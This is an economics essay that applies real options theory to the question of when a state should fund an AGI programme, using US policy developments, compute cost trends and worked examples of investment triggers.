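# When Should a State Pay for AGI? Real Options, Investment Timing and Races

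## The decision: fund an AGI programme now, later or never

Real options theory is the branch of economics about when to make irreversible investments. Economists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s with oil fields, mines and factories in mind, where a company may know that a project would be profitable but still have to choose when to start. A government that could fund artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do, faces the same kind of choice.

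An AGI programme would reach a finance ministry as a budget request for a few hundred billion dollars. The same capability will probably cost less next year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Nobody knows whether the money would produce AGI or what it would be worth, and officials might learn something about both by waiting a year. These are reasons to wait, but the defence ministry would point out that a rival state may get there first, which is a reason to hurry. The usual cost-benefit test can show whether the programme is ever worth funding, but not when to fund it.

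### What the state would be buying

A national AGI programme is an effort to build AGI that the state funds and directs. The term excludes private labs' own spending, however large, and public funding for AI research in general.

The best-known proposal for such a programme is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to have money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority grade for defence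 orders, which puts them ahead of other orders at suppliers. The Commission's definition of AGI is more demanding than the one above because it requires a system to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so a programme aimed at it would presumably cost more and take longer. The recommendation gives no budget, and its only indication of timing is the word "racing".

Eight months later, the research group Epoch AI estimated the size of such a project in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). The paper takes the term to mean a project that the US government starts, that pools private firms' AI chips, and that spends as large a share of GDP on computing as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. At the peak of Apollo, NASA took 0.8%, or about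 $244 billion.

Berg and Ho assume that a programme spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, and that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their full speed. This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Their second estimate, based on projected sales of Nvidia's chips in the United States, is about 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and they concluded that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

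One side result may interest a finance ministry more than the headline one. Pooling the chips that firms already own would alone bring the largest training run forward by about a year. Some of what a national programme delivers would therefore come from the state's authority to consolidate chips, and the Apollo-sized budget would buy only the rest.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out a lot. They assume the money and political support are available. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could cut off the hardware, and a buyer of this size would push up the price of chips. Labs also run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and more money might not shorten the time these take. For a state deciding whether to pay, the biggest gap is that the estimate covers only computation. It doesn't show that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would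 produce AGI, or what the result would be worth. Their budget calculation also requires three years of spending, which no government has begun, so a state that started today could meet the 2027 date only by taking over chips that companies have bought in the meantime.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

US officials now use the language of such a project to talk about AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises this and several other comparisons for steering AI policy off course. The federal website that carries the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* has the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", followed by "We intend to win it."

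According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" can therefore mean any AI in official American usage, and a federal programme with the phrase in its name is not necessarily trying to build AGI.

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a large public effort. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have added $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and access to models (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The federal money pays scientists to use AI in 278 research projects, which agencies picked from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White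 House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 2% of a year's spending at Apollo scale.

The other new body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at its head. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal agencies and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its first job is to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role within 120 days, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, which makes the report due around the start of February 2027.

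Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes Clayton's case for urgency: "The risk of not being first is high." A few days earlier, Trump had told industry executives that the US has "a very big lead". Both may be true, but a state that is far ahead can wait longer than one that is about to lose its place. How much longer depends on how quickly a lead can disappear.

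Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a debate in Congress over guardrails for private companies, which the Democrats will be able to push when they take control next year. Washington has the Commission's proposal and much talk of a race, but it has no funded national AGI programme and has not decided whether to start one.

### Discounting, sunk costs and options

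To compare money spent now with later benefits, an investor discounts the benefits. A dollar today can earn interest, so at an interest rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. In general, a benefit *B* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. The choice of rate greatly affects the present value of distant benefits. A gain of $100 billion in thirty years is worth about $36 billion today at a rate of 3.5%, and about $13 billion at 7%.

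The net present value (NPV) of a project is the sum of its discounted benefits minus its cost, and the NPV rule is to invest whenever it is above zero. This rule is right for a now-or-never choice, but it can go wrong when the investor could invest next year instead and the cost is sunk, meaning that the investor can't recover the money after spending it. The cost of a data centre is only partly sunk, since its owner can rent it out or sell it, but the money spent on electricity and salaries for a training run is fully sunk.

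An option is a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. A government that has not yet funded an AGI programme has such an option, because it can spend the money next year but does not have to. Spending the money now uses up the option, and the net present value (NPV) rule ignores the option's value.

Small numbers make the point clearer. A project costs 100, all of it sunk, and interest is 10%. If the investor builds today, the project yields a benefit of 10 by the end of the first year. At that moment everyone also learns what it will be worth from then on, which is either 180 or 60, with equal chances, so 120 on average. Building today is worth

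−100 + (10 + 120) / 1.1 = 18.2

and the NPV rule approves it. Now let the investor wait a year and build only if the value turns out to be 180. Half the time this brings in 180 − 100 = 80, and half the time the investor walks away with nothing. Seen from today, waiting is worth

0.5 × 80 / 1.1 = 36.4

or twice as much. It is worth checking where the extra 18.2 comes from. By waiting, the investor keeps the 100 for a year and earns interest on it, which is worth 9.1 today, but also misses the first year's benefit, which is worth 9.1 as well. Those two cancel. What is left is the bad case, in which the early builder owns something worth 60 that cost 100. Avoiding a loss of 40 half the time, discounted by a year, is worth exactly 18.2.

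Waiting is worth more than building today in the original example because the cost is sunk and no rival can take the project. If the builder could get the full 100 back at the end of the year, building today would also be worth 36.4, and waiting would gain nothing. If there were an even chance that a rival would take the entire project during the year, and building today would shut the rival out, waiting would be worth only 18.2, the same as building today. The NPV rule still works if the investor counts the lost option as a cost. In the original example, the investor should then build today only if the project's NPV, before subtracting that cost, is above 36.4 rather than above zero.

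### How a state differs from a firm

Economists worked out most of this for companies, which count only their own profits. A state is supposed to count gains to all its residents, including cheaper medicine and protection from attack, and subtract the losses of people whom the new system puts out of work. This usually makes a project worth more to the state than to a firm. The project is worth less if private labs would build the same system anyway, because the state should then count only what its programme adds, such as getting the system months earlier or having more control over how people use it. A purely national calculation leaves out harm to foreigners unless someone decides to include it.

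Firms and governments also use different discount rates. A firm has to use the return its lenders and shareholders demand. Many governments use a lower "social" rate from the formula *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*, where *ρ* is impatience plus the chance that a disaster wipes out the benefits, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The British Treasury has long used 3.5%, with 1.5% for *ρ*, 1 for *η* and 2% for *g*. The formula is awkward to apply to AGI because the programme's success would change *g*. If AGI raised growth to 10% a year, the formula would give 11.5%, and benefits in the distant future would have very little present value.

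States can also spread risk more widely. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that a government which divides a project's risk among enough taxpayers can judge the project by its average outcome alone, provided that the payoff does not rise and fall with national income. A complete loss of $250 billion would cost each resident of the United States about $735, which is unpleasant but survivable. Arrow and Lind's condition looks doubtful for AGI, however, because the payoff, if it came, would be a large part of national income. A state also could not spread the risk of a catastrophe that hit every taxpayer at once. Even when risk can be spread, the case for waiting remains, since the investor in the example above cared only about averages and still did better by waiting.

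Legislatures also pass budgets one year at a time, while Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that it is a "decade-long endeavor". In late November it was running on the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work. The money also competes with other science, since overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Commission's request for multiyear contracting authority makes more sense given these constraints.

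Yearly budgets give the state regular chances to stop a programme that is going badly, but they also mean that a ministry cannot count on having the same choice next year, because the money or the majority may be gone. A firm with an oil lease knows when its option to drill expires. Officials who think their option to fund a programme may lapse at the next election have a reason to spend early, whatever the project's merits.

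### A $250 billion example

Suppose that a state can build AGI today for $250 billion, which it must pay all at once and cannot recover. Whatever year the system arrives, its benefits to the state's residents have a present value of $300 billion at that date. The state discounts at 5% a year.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what AGI would really cost. The cost used here is close to one year of spending at Apollo's peak, whereas the project Berg and Ho describe would last three such years and cost about $730 billion. The $300 billion value has no evidence behind it. It was chosen because timing is hardest to decide when a project is worth slightly more than it costs. People who favour a race would put the value far higher. If it were $30 trillion, a year's delay would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than five times the price of the programme, and no plausible saving on chips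 would justify waiting.

With the value at $300 billion, the NPV is 300 − 250 = $50 billion, so under the NPV rule the state should start. If it waits a year and starts on identical terms, it gets the same $50 billion a year later, which is worth $47.6 billion today, a loss of $2.4 billion. The state therefore gains nothing by waiting if nothing changes. But if the price falls by just 1% over the year, to $247.5 billion, the later start is worth 52.5 / 1.05 = $50 billion today, which exactly makes up the loss. The cost of a given AI capability has been falling much faster than that.

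## Waiting for a lower price: falling costs without uncertainty

The 1% figure came from comparing only two start dates, today and a year from today. A state can start whenever it likes, so it also needs to know how far the price should fall before it does. This is easiest to work out for a state that has no rival and knows every number in advance, because its only reason to wait is that the programme will cost less later.

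### The rule for a lone investor

Call the cost of the programme today *C*, and suppose it falls at a steady rate *g*. Once the system exists, it yields a benefit of *B* every year for good, and the state discounts at *r*. Now take a state that could build today but is thinking of waiting one more month. It would lose a month of benefits, *B*/12. It would also keep its money for a month, which is worth *rC*/12 in interest, and then pay a lower price, which saves another *gC*/12. Waiting pays as long as the savings are larger than the loss, so the state should build when

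*B* = (*r* + *g*)*C*

Calculus gives the same result. A start after *T* years is worth e⁻ʳᵀ(*B*/*r* − *C*e⁻ᵍᵀ) today, where *B*/*r* is the present value of receiving *B* every year forever. This value is largest when the yearly benefit *B* equals (*r* + *g*) times the price at the date of building. Under the NPV rule, the state would build as soon as *B*/*r* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *B* exceeds *rC*. The NPV rule leaves out *gC*, the yearly saving from falling prices that the state gives up by building now.

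This example uses the $250 billion programme again, with *r* at 5%, but the system now brings in $100 billion a year. (The $300 billion value used earlier amounts to only $15 billion a year.) The cost falls at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Because that rate applies to the remaining cost, the cost after one year is 37% of its starting level, or $92 billion, rather than zero.

Benefits of $100 billion a year forever are worth $2,000 billion at a 5% discount rate, so building today for $250 billion has a net value of $1,750 billion. The NPV rule would approve the programme at a yearly benefit of $12.5 billion. Because the cost is falling so fast, though, building today is justified only if the benefit is at least 1.05 × 250 = $262.5 billion a year. The state should therefore wait until the cost falls to 100 / 1.05 = $95 billion, which takes about 12 months. The project's net value will then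 be $1,905 billion, or about $1,815 billion discounted to today.

By waiting a year, the state saves $159 billion on the price, in today's money, and gives up $94 billion in benefits. This raises the value of the project by $65 billion, which is less than 4%. A 4% chance of losing the whole project during that year would be enough to make waiting a mistake.

Waiting adds much more value to a project that is barely worth its cost. If the benefits are $15 billion a year, the state should wait almost three years, until the price is about $14 billion. Waiting raises the project's value from $50 billion to about $248 billion. Delay is worthwhile only if the cost falls faster than *B*/*C* − *r*. This threshold is 1% a year for benefits of $15 billion a year, which matches the earlier figure, and 35% a year for benefits of $100 billion.

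A faster fall in cost raises the hurdle, (*r* + *g*)*C*, so the price has further to fall before the state should build, but it also falls faster. If the cost fell tenfold each year (a *g* of 230%), the state should wait for a price of $43 billion instead of $95 billion, which would take nine months instead of twelve. The wait is ln[(*r* + *g*)*C*/*B*]/*g* years, and its numerator grows only logarithmically with *g* while its denominator grows in direct proportion. At slow rates of decline the higher hurdle matters more, so a faster decline lengthens the wait, which is only three and a half months at a *g* of 40%. With these numbers the wait is longest when *g* is close to 100%, so no rate of decline would justify waiting more than about a year.

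Project appraisers have long used a year-by-year version of the rule for roads, water systems and power plants. In *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection*, Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011) state that the planner should postpone if a year's interest on the cost is larger than the benefit lost by postponing plus the change in the cost over the year. They had rising costs in mind, which are a reason to build sooner. A falling cost makes the change negative, which is a reason to wait. In the $100 billion example, the cost falls by $158 billion in the first year, more than the benefit lost, so the state postpones. It builds after that year because waiting a second year would lower the cost by only $58 billion.

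The benefit in the rule is what the state loses by waiting, not the lifetime total. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a road whose traffic grows with population and income. Its lifetime benefits may justify building it today, but building it later may still be better because few people would drive on it at first. If firms needed ten years to learn to use AGI, its lifetime value could be enormous but its first-year benefit small, so a lone state would lose little by waiting.

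### Starting late to finish early

The same trade-off applies to a single computation. In a half-joking paper from December 1999, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes *N* months on today's machine then takes *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months on a machine bought *s* months from now. Once the *s* months of waiting are included, any delay makes a short calculation finish later, but some delay makes a long one finish earlier.

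If the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, the cutoff is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts at once, while a longer one finishes soonest if the buyer waits until a new machine could do it in 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months today would finish in 38 months if the buyer waited a year to start, about three months sooner than if it started immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues considered only the finishing date, so their formula leaves out the interest rate and the benefit of the result.

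*The longest training run*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022), applies similar reasoning to AI training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computation as possible by a deadline, and who buys hardware on the day the run starts and keeps it until the end. If the deadline is *L* years away, a short delay of *d* years cuts the running time by a fraction *d*/*L*, but the same budget then buys hardware that is faster by a fraction of about *gd*, where *g* is the annual rate of improvement. The loss and the gain balance when *L* = 1/*g*, so a developer planning a longer run would get more computation by starting later on newer chips.

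The result depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues used growth rates of 0.28 a year for hardware, 0.54 for software and 1.03 for the budgets that companies were willing to spend:

| What improves with waiting | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 6.5 months |
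| Hardware and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Rising budgets stop mattering in the fifth row because the developer can start now and spend next year's money next year. Software progress lowers the limit again in the last row, assuming the developer has to fix the training method at the start. Epoch added that case in May 2026.

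The software figure in the table came from image recognition between 2012 and 2019. In 2025, Epoch AI replaced it with a threefold gain a year, estimated hardware gains at 35% a year, and calculated a limit on training runs of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

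There is little evidence that developers plan this way. A 2023 test of the original model on 95 past runs found that the average run used chips two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. New chip generations arrive only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run will usually end up buying the same chip. The model also counts the full price of the hardware as a cost of one run, although the owner can use or rent out the chips afterwards. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which is consistent with all but the shortest of the limits. This is weak support for them, because many other models would also predict runs of under a year.

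The answer also changes for a developer who can rent any number of chips, who should wait until just before the deadline and then run a huge number of them briefly. Sevilla and colleagues set this case aside because it only works for a run that needs a small fraction of the world's rentable chips. A national AGI programme would need a large fraction, so the limit for developers who buy their chips fits it better.

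### How fast the price is falling

The cost of training a system to a given level is the amount of computation it needs times the price of computation. Both have been falling, and economists and AI researchers know the price much better than the amount.

According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation (90% range: 36% to 66%). This is faster than the 32% a year that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, but most of the gain came after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar rose about 6% a year, and then it roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A state that waited from early 2023 to mid-2024 would have gained very little. These figures use manufacturers' peak speeds, which real workloads don't reach.

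Rental prices can even rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage of chips in early 2026, when demand for AI coding tools soared. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, the hourly price of a one-year rental of an H100, an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A government that had waited those five months for a lower price would have paid 38% more for the same chip.

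Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more. For years the usual figure was a threefold gain per year, from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and left out post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or reasoner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times.

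More recent estimates range from well below that figure to far above it. At the low end, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a combined gain of 1.57 times a year by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han expect their runs were too small to show all the gains. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

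*The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the price of running models, not training them. The price users paid for the same benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and about a threefold yearly gain remained after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

At the high end, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also have a median of about ten times, but they range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a gain of 16 or 60 times, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts 20 times for the following year.

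These high estimates come from finding the model that matches an earlier score with the least training computation, and very few models qualify. Ho gives an example of how misleading this can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. I would not put much weight on any single figure from this method, though I would be surprised if the true rate were below 1.5 times a year.

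The spread matters less to the example than one might expect. The table combines the 49% hardware trend with several software rates, for the programme that costs $250 billion today and yields $100 billion a year:

| Software gain a year | Fall in total cost a year | Yearly benefit needed to build today | Best wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | $112 billion | 3.5 months | $2 billion |
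| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 2.3-fold | $225 billion | 11.4 months | $51 billion |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.5-fold | $387 billion | 10.8 months | $100 billion |
| 10× (Ho) | 15-fold | $688 billion | 8.6 months | $145 billion |
| 20× (MIRI) | 30-fold | $861 billion | 7.6 months | $159 billion |

With any of the published software rates, the best wait is between about eight and eleven months. The best wait for the project that yields $15 billion a year varies more, from a little over three years at the slowest rate to 14 months at the fastest. These calculations treat each rate as known, although all of them are uncertain.

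The table also overstates the gain from waiting because it assumes that the whole cost falls. Salaries and buildings don't get cheaper each year, and Berg and Ho assumed that 20% of their project's budget would go to things other than hardware. If a fifth of the $250 billion stayed fixed and the rest fell at the 100% rate, the best wait would shrink from twelve months to nine, and the gain would fall from $65 billion to $37 billion.

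### A fixed capability or the frontier

Every rate above is for a fixed level of capability, but the most advanced systems are getting more expensive to train. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, each year the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, even though chip performance per dollar rises 49%.

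Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, offer an explanation for why cheaper chips don't make models cheaper to train. They consider a company that sells access to a language model and chooses the model's size to maximise profit. In a middle version of their theory, when chips become twice as cost-effective, the company trains a model about twice as large on about twice as much data. This takes about four times the computation at half the price per unit, so the training bill roughly doubles. The bill falls only if the company has run out of training data, because it then has no use for the extra computation.

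The falling-cost rule implies the opposite for a state that wants to own the leading system, because the price of the lead rises. If the lead costs $250 billion today and its price grows 3.5-fold a year, it will cost $875 billion next year and, after about 20 months, more than the $2,000 billion that the whole project is worth in the example. In the formula, *g* is negative, so the state never has a reason to wait for a better price.

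Whether the price is falling or rising depends on which benefits the state wants. AGI is a fixed level of capability, and so is the Commission's more demanding version of it. The price of reaching a fixed level is falling, and that is the price that matters to a state that wants medical research and extra output, since it gets these even if another country has something better. A state that wants military superiority over a rival has to be ahead, and the price of that is rising. The American proposals mix the two aims, and "We intend to win it" is about being ahead.

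Even for a fixed level of capability, the estimates don't cover a level that nobody has reached yet. They measure how quickly a capability gets cheaper after someone has shown it, hence "catch-up" in MIRI's title. Much of that fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the drop in running costs to it. As Ho points out, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't help a developer go beyond them with the same computation. A state that intends to build the first AGI will have no existing AGI to distil, so it should probably plan on a rate nearer the bottom of the table. The faster rates are available to a state that lets someone else go first, leaving aside what it would give up by doing so.

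### Who pays for the fall

The rule also treats the price as falling by itself. Chip companies paid for Moore's law, though it may have looked automatic to an astronomer in 1999. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, hardware and software become more efficient only when someone spends money on research. In an optional setting of the model, investors ignore part of the benefit their research brings to others, and so spend too little on it. A state that waits for the price to fall benefits from other investors' research in this way.

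Tadepalli estimates that over recent years each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, while the leading labs' research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If the staff stopped growing, each further doubling of cumulative effort would take longer than the last, and the price would fall more slowly. AI systems could make up for this by doing more of the research themselves. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress then accelerates without any extra staff or chips in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the simulations draw on noisy data about past AI development. If progress did accelerate in this way, the price would fall fastest for those who already had such systems.

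Algorithmic progress may depend as much on the size of computers as on the number of researchers. An earlier Epoch study estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing them one at a time from small models. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold reduction.

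Language models used to rely on a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Since about 2017 they have used the transformer, which compares all the words at once. Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold over the range they tested. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for.

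On this account, much of what looks like steady invention came from companies building bigger computers and so getting more out of a few old ideas. If spending on computation stalled, the efficiency gains would slow down too, and a country with small computers would have seen little of them. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. As training runs get larger, the efficiency of a current design grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

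But the evidence for this is thin. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to 10²², a hundred thousand times more. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by bigger computers. Patel and Han's results also support this explanation, although their models were small too.

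Private companies are paying for now, so a state can wait at their expense, but it is unclear how long they will continue. Hao and Merrill find that current training budgets are too high to maximise profit unless customers value each improvement in quality almost as much as the one before. The budgets are also too high if chip progress stalls or data runs out. A state that expects the price to fall tenfold by next year is therefore relying partly on investors to keep funding these budgets.

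If the companies did stop, the state could still bring the price down by funding the research itself, but it would have to count that spending as a cost of waiting. If it spends *R* a year on research, the rule becomes *B* + *R* = (*r* + *g*)*C*. Suppose that in the original example the state must spend $50 billion a year on research to keep the cost falling at the 100% rate. It should then build after just under seven months, when the price is $143 billion, and waiting gains it $28 billion instead of $65 billion.

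## The option value of waiting under uncertainty

A state that knows every number in advance can still gain by waiting for a lower price. A real ministry would not know what AGI is worth, and its estimate would change each year as AI models improved or fell short of expectations. This uncertainty would give it another reason to wait, even if the price never fell again. The investor whose project turned out to be worth either 180 or 60 learned its value all at once. When news keeps coming, the investor also has to decide how high the estimated value must be before building.

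### A value that keeps moving

McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved this problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made their solution the standard one. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper of the same name opens with the example of a government that plans to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always delay digging, but it can't restore the park's ecology afterwards. It should therefore dig only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and McDonald and Siegel work out how large that margin should be.

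The investor can pay a fixed, sunk cost *I* at any date and receive a project worth *V* on that date. *V* is the present value of the project's expected future benefits. Everyone knows the current *V* but not its future values, because it changes at random from moment to moment in proportion to its size, much as a share price does. This process is called geometric Brownian motion.

The volatility, *σ*, is one of the two rates that describe the process, and it measures how widely *V* may swing in a year. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at about 20%. If the $300 billion programme had that volatility and no trend, its value a year from now would have about a two-in-three chance of lying between $240 billion and $360 billion. At a volatility of 60%, the range would be $140 billion to $460 billion.

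The cost of delay, *δ*, is the yearly benefit an investor forgoes while a project does not exist, as a fraction of the project's value. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares it to the dividend on a share. Someone who holds only an option to buy the share gains when its price rises, but gets no dividends. If *δ* were zero, investors would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became. For an investor who cares only about average returns, a project has to return the interest rate *r* in total, so if it provides benefits at rate *δ*, its value grows at *r* − *δ* on average.

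### Choosing the trigger

The best policy is to wait until *V* first reaches a trigger level, then build at once. A higher trigger gives a larger gain, but it comes later and may never come. McDonald and Siegel showed that a dollar payable when *V* first reaches a trigger *V\** is worth (*V*/*V\**)ᵝ dollars today, where *β* is a number above 1 that depends on *r*, *δ* and *σ*. A plan to build at *V\** is therefore worth (*V\** − *I*)(*V*/*V\**)ᵝ.

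Pindyck's baseline sets *r* and *δ* at 4% and *σ* at 20%, which makes *β* 2. If a programme costs $250 billion and is worth $300 billion, building today gains $50 billion. Waiting to build until the programme's value reaches $400 billion is worth 150 × 0.75² ≈ $84 billion today, and waiting until it reaches $600 billion is worth 350 × 0.5² = $87.5 billion. The best plan, worth 250 × 0.6² = $90 billion, is to wait until the value reaches $500 billion, twice the cost.

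Textbooks find this point with two conditions. "Value matching" requires that, at the trigger, the option be worth what the investor gets by using it, *V\** − *I*. This is true of any trigger, so a second condition, "smooth pasting", is needed to identify the best one. It requires that a small change in *V* at the trigger change the value of the option by as much as it changes the gain from building. Suppose the state plans to build when *V* reaches $400 billion. If it waits a little longer at that point, a $1 billion rise in *V* adds $1 billion to its gain from building, but a $1 billion fall takes only about $0.75 billion off the value of its option. Waiting is worthwhile, so the trigger is too low. At $600 billion the fall would take off about $1.17 billion, so the state should have built sooner. At $500 billion the two amounts are equal, so that is the best trigger.

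Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains the condition in economic terms. An investor who waits for *V* to improve loses the benefits that would have come in the meantime, but pays the cost later, which lowers its present value. At the trigger, this loss equals the saving. A lone investor facing no uncertainty would make the same comparison and, with a constant price, would build as soon as the programme yielded $10 billion a year, the interest on its cost. At a trigger of $500 billion, the programme yields 4% of its value, or $20 billion a year. The state requires twice the yield because benefits that look sufficient today may shrink after it has paid.

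Together, the two conditions give the trigger:

*V\** = [*β*/(*β* − 1)] *I*

The number *β* comes from the fact that an unused option pays nothing, so its value must grow at the interest rate on average. That growth has one part from the trend in *V* and another from its swings, which gives the equation

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*β* − *r* = 0

The larger solution is

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

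### What the trigger depends on

The table applies the formula to the $250 billion programme, with *r* at 4% and a current value of $300 billion.

| Cost of delay (*δ*) | Volatility (*σ*) | *β* | Trigger | Value today of the best plan | Chance that *V* ever reaches the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 2.0 | $500 billion (2 × cost) | $90 billion | 60% |
| 4% | 60% | 1.2 | $1,586 billion (6.3 × cost) | $185 billion | 19% |
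| 20% | 60% | 2.0 | $500 billion (2 × cost) | $90 billion | 38% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.2 | $280 billion (1.1 × cost) | $50 billion | Already there |

Higher volatility raises the trigger. At 60% volatility, the state should wait until the programme is worth more than six times its cost, and there is an 81% chance that it never builds. The option is still worth more than in the first row, because the state gains from large rises in the programme's value and can choose not to build if the value falls. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while cutting spending on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but they had also become harder to predict.

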